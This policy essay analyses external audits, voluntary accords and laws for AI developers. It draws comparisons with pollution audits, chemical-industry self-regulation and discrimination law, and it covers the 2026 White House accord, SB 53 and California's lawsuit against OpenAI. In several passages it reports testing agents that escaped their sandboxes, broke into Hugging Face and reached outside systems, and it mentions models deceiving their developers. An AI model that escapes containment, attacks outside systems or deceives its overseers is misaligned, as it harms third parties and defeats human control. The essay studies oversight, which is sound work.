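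All of these approaches leave the choice of evaluator to the company. Taking that choice away was a central part of the Gujarat reform. Developers could instead pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could assign evaluators and pay them a fixed rate from the fund. A developer could object to an evaluator on specific security grounds but could not choose a replacement.

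Assigning evaluators to developers purely at random would be difficult because few organizations could assess whether an advanced AI model is misaligned. The Gujarat experiment, by comparison, had 42 audit firms in its first year. An evaluator that examined a different developer each year would also carry confidential knowledge from one competitor to another. The independent body might have to choose from a short list and impose strict confidentiality rules.

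Back-checks would be easier to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model and publish how often the results agreed. This would work well for a test with a clear score, such as how often a model gives dangerous instructions, but less well for a judgment that risk is "low". Two honest experts may disagree on that judgment, and catastrophic risk can't be measured with an instrument as soot can.

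Duflo and colleagues mention another way to test an inspector, which the economist Rahman proposed in theory. Whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A developer's board could hide 20 known cases of bad behavior among a million ordinary transcripts and count how many the evaluator found. If the evaluator found only five, its report that it had seen nothing else alarming would be worth much less.

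### A checklist for outside checks

Outsiders can judge an external check by its terms before they see its results. The table applies six questions to METR's investigation at OpenAI and to the arrangement Anthropic announced in October.

| Question | METR at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | METR at Anthropic since October 2026 | A stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluator? | OpenAI | Anthropic | An independent body |
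| Who pays? | Nobody paid a fee; OpenAI supplied free use of its models | METR's standard policy is to take no payment for such work | A common fund pays a fixed rate |
| What access does the evaluator have to staff and records? | Nine researchers and about 1,300 transcripts, but no direct access to systems | Internal tools and access similar to an employee's | The same, plus the right to interview anyone in private |
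| Who controls publication? | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Anthropic cannot veto conclusions but can redact evidence | A third party rules on disputed redactions |
| Does anyone come back to check the repair? | METR returned twice for more data, but the remedies were out of scope | METR has reviewed more than one risk report | A different team returns on a date set in advance |
| What follows from a bad finding? | Mainly publicity | Mainly publicity | A release or training run waits until the company has fixed the problem |

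Anthropic's terms are better than METR's were at OpenAI, particularly on access. The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI let outsiders into an ongoing investigation only weeks after the incident. OpenAI could show that it has learned from the experience by giving its next investigators the right to study causes and remedies.

Anthropic has also moved slightly closer to independent appointment. Its trustees can now demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This gives outsiders some protection against managers choosing an evaluator for being easy to please, although the trustees are still part of the company's own governance.

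Outsiders can easily misjudge how payment affects an auditor's independence. A paid auditor with guaranteed access and a fixed fee may be freer to criticize than an unpaid one who needs an invitation. In Gujarat, the auditors who reported more truthfully earned nearly twice the usual fee. It was important that someone other than the plant paid them and that they could lose part of the fee for a false report.

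Both AI arrangements are weakest in the consequences they attach to a bad review. METR's finding that Anthropic's report was "far from adequate" did not automatically delay a model or oblige the company to strengthen its monitoring. Signatories of the White House accord have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But an auditor whose findings the company may ignore is in much the same position as NASA's outside reviewers, who gave accurate warnings for years but could only advise. A developer could bind itself by writing into its safety framework that an evaluator's objection delays a release for 30 days unless the board publicly overrules it. Outsiders would then learn of every serious objection, whether or not the board agreed with it.

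## Laws, lawsuits and voluntary accords

A developer can disagree with an auditor's warning and carry on, but regulators, courts and large customers can penalize it for doing so. Companies know this and often promise to regulate themselves while lawmakers are still deciding whether to intervene. Researchers have studied the results of such promises in other industries, where they could measure pollution or read court rulings.

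### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed all American chemical companies. Favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

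Members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but the program set no targets for pollution. For example, a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing its waste by using less paper in its offices. Each member graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The program required no outside inspection. A director of the association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

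*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used the reports on toxic emissions that larger US plants must file each year with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and its members owned about a third of the plants.

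King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how small a spill counts as an emergency under federal rules. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry that year. Without this step, a company could have looked bad merely because it was large or made products that cause a lot of pollution.

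Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Once the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox then repeated the analysis, comparing each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The estimated effect was still negative, but small enough to be due to chance. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so this comparison rested on few cases. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the program had slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

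The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully have advertised a large improvement. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while other companies began improving faster. An outsider would have noticed this only by comparing the two groups, as with the banks that had to add risk committees.

Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier, or they may already have made the cheapest cuts. The study also did not measure accidents or worker safety, where members may have done better.

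King and Lenox suspected that a shared program can act as a "smoke screen" that makes the worst companies harder to pick out. Without one, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. After an accident, a member company's lawyers can also cite the program as evidence of care.

### Which promises companies keep

Self-regulation worked better in nuclear power, where a regulator could act on the findings of the industry's own inspectors at INPO. King and Lenox noted that INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

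Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

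Inspection helps because inspectors who keep coming back can see whether a plant kept its promise. Threats do not help, because a plant that made the promise to escape a penalty has achieved its aim once the penalty goes away. Regulators do not choose at random which plants to watch, so closely watched plants may also differ from the others in ways the study could not measure.

Customers can apply similar pressure. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China certified to standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). How fully the companies complied depended partly on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers checked and what punishment the companies expected from them. AI developers also hold ISO certificates, for information security among other things. A bank that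 buys a developer's models would learn more by asking for the audit results than for the certificate.

The chemical industry eventually strengthened Responsible Care. By 2002, it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the program achieve its promise. Publishing a comparison of members and non-members may therefore have partly substituted for sanctions.

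### How company procedures become proof of compliance

The way companies respond to a law can also weaken it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out what a fair employer must do. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies, which spread from company to company as signs of good management. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that judges then learned what compliance looks like from the companies they were judging. She called this legal endogeneity because the organizations a law regulates help determine what it means.

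In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues analyzed 1,024 federal rulings on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly accepted employers' formal procedures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. They were more likely to do so when the case depended on something about the employer that they could not observe directly. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman found that employers were much more likely to win when judges reasoned this way.

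Suppose an employee says her manager passed her over for promotion because she is a woman, and the company shows the court its grievance procedure. A deferential judge treats the procedure as a sign that the company is fair, while a more careful one asks how many complaints the company received, how many it upheld and what happened to the people who complained.

Some employers who won may have deserved to, since a company with good procedures may discriminate less. A review of Edelman's work, *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), raised the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. Research on diversity programs offers a partial answer, because management became more diverse after companies put someone in charge of diversity.

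A judge can observe even less about an AI model than about a promotion decision. A court or regulator that cannot assess the model may instead treat the practices of the developer's main competitors as the standard, and ask whether the developer also had a safety framework, a board committee and an outside auditor. Almost any large developer could pass that test, however it trains its models.

### The White House accord

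On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

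The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced dates agreed with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the five steps in the first two columns below. The other columns give hypothetical ways to carry them out.

| Deadline | Step | Ceremonial fulfilment | Substantive fulfilment |
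|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Existing staff get a new team name | The team has its own computing power and can stop a test or training run |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor confirms that written policies exist | The auditor reads unedited transcripts and publishes its conclusions |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap lists goals for "the coming months" | Each control has a date and a test that it could fail |
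| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The company writes down what it already does | The standards rule out something the company now does, and it stops |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Directors listen to a presentation by managers | Directors question the auditor in private and publish what they decided |

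The order of the steps makes ceremonial compliance easier. Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may begin work without knowing which standards to apply. The board committee could meet on the day the standards take effect, before anyone has had time to break them. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could sign a contract on December 31 and wait years for a report.

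The commitment on boards is the weakest. Under the White House's wording, which appears in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have" the committee meet by January 31, so a company that tried but missed the date would still have complied.

There is still a good case for the accord. It requires an outside audit, which California's main AI safety law does not. It also sets the same dates for all six companies, which reduces the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause. The accord may have the most effect on the companies that had done the least on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI already worked with outside evaluators, so outsiders learn little from seeing them hire an auditor. Hiring one would be a bigger step for Meta and for SpaceX's xAI, which both received grades in the D range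 for safety in late 2025.

Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, so in 2026 the realistic alternative to the pact may have been no federal commitment. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start". But the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The pact's text leaves room for later laws, and if Congress writes one, it will have several companies' standards to compare.

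But the accord has the main weakness of the early Responsible Care program, because it prescribes teams, audits and meetings but leaves the results to each company. Even a company that planned to change nothing had good reason to sign. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a September poll in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

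Short and Toffel's findings give a mixed forecast. The companies made their promise without an explicit threat of penalty, which is a favorable sign. But three of the six had recently disclosed that their models had broken into or reached outside systems, and plants with poor records were more likely to break their promises.

Close surveillance is also uncertain. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and commissioned a report on risks including model control and accountability. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last deadline. It could use that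 time to publish which companies met each step and how.

The officials who watch the companies also need some distance from politics. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the federal center for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Straits Times noted that Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who attended the signing, gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Both facts are reasons to make the auditors' findings public, though neither shows that officials will be lenient.

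### Safety measures that keep regulators away

Voluntary measures can also make binding rules less likely. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) compares such measures to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a larger fire has no fuel left. A company that already has a safety policy can argue that a law is unnecessary or should leave the details to the company.

Yew and Judge find a circular argument in how developers describe their safety tests. Companies present the tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs more safeguards, which supports self-regulation. They also describe the science of testing as too immature for lawmakers to rely on. In 2024, when California was considering a stricter bill, Amodei wrote that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the companies' own tests look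 more authoritative, while legislation can be delayed.

They also quote Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its new safety policy would not alter current uses of its model Claude or disrupt the availability of its products. That is reassuring for customers, but it gives outsiders looking for a costly signal a reason to expect little from the policy in the short run.

Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety measures are ineffective, and a measure can both protect the public and discourage a law. Their evidence is mainly company statements and earlier examples from other industries, so it cannot show that any particular law failed because of a voluntary policy. Amodei may also have been right, since developers have revised their own thresholds repeatedly since 2023, which would have been much harder for a legislature.

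One way to test their argument is to watch how a company responds when lawmakers propose to make its promises binding. Anthropic endorsed California's next bill, SB 53, before it became law in 2025. A company that wanted only to keep lawmakers away would have had little reason to do so. The endorsement looks less flattering under Edelman's theory, because SB 53 has each developer write the framework the state will judge it against.

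### Binding rules in California, New York and Europe

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year before the White House accord. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognized way to meet compulsory duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that decline to sign, as Meta did, must show in another way that they meet those duties.

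| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main written duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Write a framework and report to regulators on each of the most capable models |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
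| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 makes policy–practice decoupling riskier. A large developer now breaks the law if it doesn't follow its published framework, and it must publish and explain any important change within 30 days. But the law does not set the content of the promises, so it does little about means–ends decoupling. It may even encourage companies to promise less, since the attorney general has nothing to enforce if the wording is vague.

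For a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $600 million. California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million, or 26 minutes of the same company's sales. A California case could still hurt the company through bad publicity and the documents it reveals, but the fine alone would not change a decision about a major launch.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers injuries or deaths after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in, the year's best-known AI accident, injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report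 it probably depends on how a lawyer reads the clause on deception. A definition this narrow will miss many smaller incidents that could serve as warnings.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not clearly cover reports to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR. This gap matters in disputes like Tomek Korbak's with OpenAI, and lawmakers could close it by adding approved evaluators to the list of recipients.

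### What OpenAI wrote to comply

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it linked directly to the California law and the EU code. The framework therefore shows what these rules changed, at least on paper.

The clearest change is the return of manipulation as a risk category. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the EU code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, and the law has brought the category back in the new document. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it does not yet give any for manipulation, which leaves no threshold for a model to cross. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and writes that monitoring after release may work better than tests before it.

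OpenAI also committed to assess the new framework at least once every 12 months and to decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Important changes go to the safety committee of its nonprofit's board and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. These duties are modest, but outsiders can check the published changes, and deadlines are harder to reinterpret than a promise to keep improving.

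The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal use only in some cases where models get around oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The framework's security measures include running models in sandboxes with restricted network access, but less than two months later agents had escaped from their sandboxes.

More important, OpenAI designated this document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under California law. The commitment to halt development of a model with critical hacking abilities is in the Preparedness Framework, so if OpenAI broke that commitment, California would probably find it harder to treat the breach as a violation of SB 53. Having two documents may be sensible, since a company can promise more than the law requires, but outsiders should check which promises are in the enforceable one.

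Edelman's theory predicts much of this. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the framework and determines which ones are necessary, although safety staff can propose them. OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts, who might constrain the company, but the framework doesn't require it to. A regulator could counter this by asking for records of how OpenAI has used the framework, such as how many models it held back because the remaining risk was too high.

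### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. OpenAI's two August accounts differ on whether early signals "should have" or only "could have" led it to respond sooner, and lawyers on both sides are likely to care about the difference. Basu notes that on the day of the White House signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

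OpenAI can respond that few people expected the agents to cooperate, and that it published a detailed report and paid for better monitoring. A court would have to decide whether this shows that the company was careful or only that it regretted what happened.

Each side in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The state could ask for the full record of the June 27 alert, including who advised that the test could continue and whether a launch schedule influenced the advice. It could also ask whether anyone told the board's safety committee about the earlier escapes. Sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit has already made public the committee's two formal requests for a delay.

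A lawsuit may still leave much hidden, because courts often let companies keep trade secrets and security details confidential, and most civil cases settle before trial. It can also harm safety. If California wins mainly by quoting OpenAI's own reports, other developers will learn to publish less after an accident. The state could reduce this risk by relying on internal records and giving credit for prompt disclosure.

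The remedy will determine whether the case changes anything inside the company. Boeing's large settlement in 2021 did not change how its factories worked, but the FAA's later cap directly limited production. For OpenAI, the closest equivalent to that cap would be a court order that requires unannounced shutdown drills and suspends high-risk testing if staff fail to stop the model in time.
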